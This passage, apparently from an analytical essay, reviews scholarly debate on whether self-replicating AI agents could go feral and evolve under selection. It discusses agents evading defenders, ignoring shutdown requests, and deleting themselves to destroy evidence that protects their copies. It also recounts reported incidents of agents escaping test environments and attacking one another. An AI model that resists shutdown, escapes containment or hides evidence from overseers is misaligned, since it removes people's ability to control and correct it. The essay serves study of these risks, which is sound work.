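The two sides agree most about agents that copy themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich say that such systems would pose a grave danger if they competed for many generations. They say this could happen if someone released the agents by mistake or maliciously set up a contest among them. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined a military version, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of the factory that builds their offspring.

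Selection among ownerless agents favours selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's broad sense, because agents that don't spread their own kind disappear. It might favour restraint towards hosts, as in the extraction model, but only where restraint leads to more copies. It also favours agents that evade defenders' measures. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, whose widespread use promotes resistant bacteria.

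It is less clear how soon this would matter. Boudry points out that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in bats and other animals, whereas AI has no such history. A thousand generations would take almost 14 years at five days each, as in the first budget example, but about 37 days at 54 minutes each, as in Palisade's chain. Agents might also need far fewer generations than a virus, because they start with skills that developers gave them and can design their own changes.

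Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent agents would plan their own evolution, so even feral AI need not evolve blindly. Planning affects which variants appear, but not which ones survive. If a thousand agents plan a thousand different successors, defenders and limited resources still eliminate some of those lineages. Blind selection ends only if the agents, or some authority over them, also control which agents reproduce.

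Müller and colleagues cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments as evidence that the threat is close, and describe the copying in Palisade's tests as unauthorised. That description overstates the result, because the researchers told the agents to spread. A reader's comment on *What Does AI Want?* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. This weakens Boudry's claim that AI has always been under total domestication, at least with respect to confinement. But his criterion is control of reproduction, and the comment doesn't show that the agents left descendants that inherited anything.

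Even if feral agents did establish themselves, Boudry expects an arms race, not a disaster. He would use domesticated AI to hunt the feral kind. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a final winner, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But a parasite can kill most members of a species without exterminating it. The myxoma virus did not wipe out Australia's rabbits, but at first it killed almost all of those it infected.

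The practical disagreement is narrow. Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry thinks this kind of precaution leaves out what people lose when a technology is banned, and he cites nuclear power and genetically modified rice as examples. Yet he too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### Bred systems that go feral

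Any AI that escaped would descend from systems that people had trained to be helpful. A reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* therefore compares escaped AI to feral dogs rather than to wolves, which people never bred. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. By analogy, feral AI would keep much of the docility its developers gave it.

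How long that docility lasted would depend on how much it slowed the population's growth. The population in the first budget example grows at 0.15 a day. If docile copies also shut down whenever someone asks them to, and 5% of them are asked each day, they grow at only 0.10 a day. If one copy in a thousand ignores such requests and its descendants do too, the disobedient type makes up half of the population after about 138 days. Traits that don't slow growth, such as a polite tone, could last much longer.

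Selection can favor a disobedient variant only after one appears. If obedience is in the weights, an agent can't remove it by editing its text files, but it could switch to a model that refuses less. The founder may also be less obedient than a typical agent. Most house dogs that go feral were ordinary pets, but a person who wanted to release a self-replicating agent would probably choose a model that doesn't refuse, or alter one until it stopped refusing.

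### Identical copies

Biologists explain much of the help that animals give their relatives by a rule from W. D. Hamilton. Selection favours an act that costs the helper c offspring and gives a relative b extra offspring if

rb > c

where r here is relatedness (not the growth rate), roughly how much more likely the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings in most animals and 1 for identical copies. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion that it gives AI no reason to favour people is correct.

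Suppose that an agent can delete itself to destroy evidence that would give defenders a 50% chance of finding three others. It gives up one copy to save 1.5 on average. Selection favours this among identical copies, since 1.5 is greater than 1, but not among siblings, for whom the benefit is halved to 0.75. Lineages of identical agents could therefore evolve a degree of self-sacrifice that is rare among animals outside insect colonies. This strengthens the worry about ownerless agents, because removing individuals would not deter the rest. It also makes it less likely that the agents will help defenders by destroying one another.

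The common interest lasts only while copies help their own kind and no one else. A variant that accepts help and gives none spreads among copies that help everyone. Agents could guard against this by comparing files, a far more exact test of kinship than animals have. However, a cheat could present a file that isn't its own.

Identical weights don't guarantee a common aim either. The three Claude agents that deployed malware against one another in Anthropic's test had conflicting instructions. Two instances of one model that work for rival companies may be more like twins in opposing armies than cells in one body. For agents with owners, this is a reason to worry less that all instances of a model would take the same side.

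### Many instances, few variants

A million running instances of one model count as a single variant for selection on weights if they all share the same weights. Selection can act only on the differences between that model and the handful of others on the market, which slows evolution and weakens the worry that it will make AI systems selfish. But the instances also share every flaw, so an unusual situation that makes one of them behave dangerously could have the same effect on all of them.

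The individuals that selection would act on are hard to identify. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that one "system" may consist of dozens of models that run briefly for particular tasks, with no lasting entity uniting them. Drexler also says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. If so, nothing's survival depends on its own behaviour, and selection can't build up an instinct for self-preservation. *Instrumental succession* similarly argues that natural selection tied human goals to reproduction, whereas AI was engineered.

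This weakens the worry about present systems, but it may not last. A comment on *What Does AI Want?* predicts that agents with stable identities and long-term goals will arrive soon. An OpenClaw agent with its own memory files is already closer to a lasting individual than a chatbot is. Blurred boundaries can also move the problem from whole agents to smaller units. If agents share notes, text that they tend to copy into one another's memories could spread even if it made every agent work worse. Owners who monitored only whole agents might not notice the text.

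### Mixed ancestry

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less effect when improvements pass freely between lineages, as they do in AI. A family tree does predict less in that case, and a developer can copy a safety feature from a rival as easily as any other feature.

But Müller and colleagues expect evolving AI to borrow useful code much as bacteria borrow genes for antibiotic resistance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that every new model increases the variation available for selection. Mixed ancestry strengthens the worry about ownerless agents, because one lineage's way around a defence could soon spread to the others. It does more to weaken the worry about models under human control, because developers can choose what to borrow.

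### A new major transition?

In 1995 Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote the *PNAS* paper, and John Maynard Smith described the "major transitions in evolution". In several of these, units that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger one. Genes joined into chromosomes, two microbes merged into the ancestor of complex cells, and single cells formed animals and plants. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes such events as changes in the units of evolution themselves.

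Müller and colleagues see early signs of another transition. AI systems are becoming more complex, developers can pass on changes as separate modules or merge whole models, and teams of agents are beginning to act as larger units. They name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the machines it runs on and company policies still limit its evolution.

The evidence about teams is the weakest part of this claim. An operator can take one agent out of a team and use it elsewhere, whereas a liver cell can't leave the body and start its own lineage. Teams also don't generally produce new teams that inherit their arrangement, and until they do, a team of agents resembles a company department more than an organism.

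Paul Rainey has proposed a different transition, in which people and AI together become the new unit. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he imagines children receiving AI devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Families whose devices helped them have more children would then pass on both their genes and the algorithms. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) also argues that growing interdependence could let selection act on people and AI as a single unit.

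This would be the most thorough form of domestication, because a device that harmed its family would reduce its own chances of being copied. But it requires AI to pass mainly from parent to child, over human generations that each last decades. Today's assistants spread by sale and download to millions of unrelated people within weeks, so an algorithm can become common whether or not its users' families do well.
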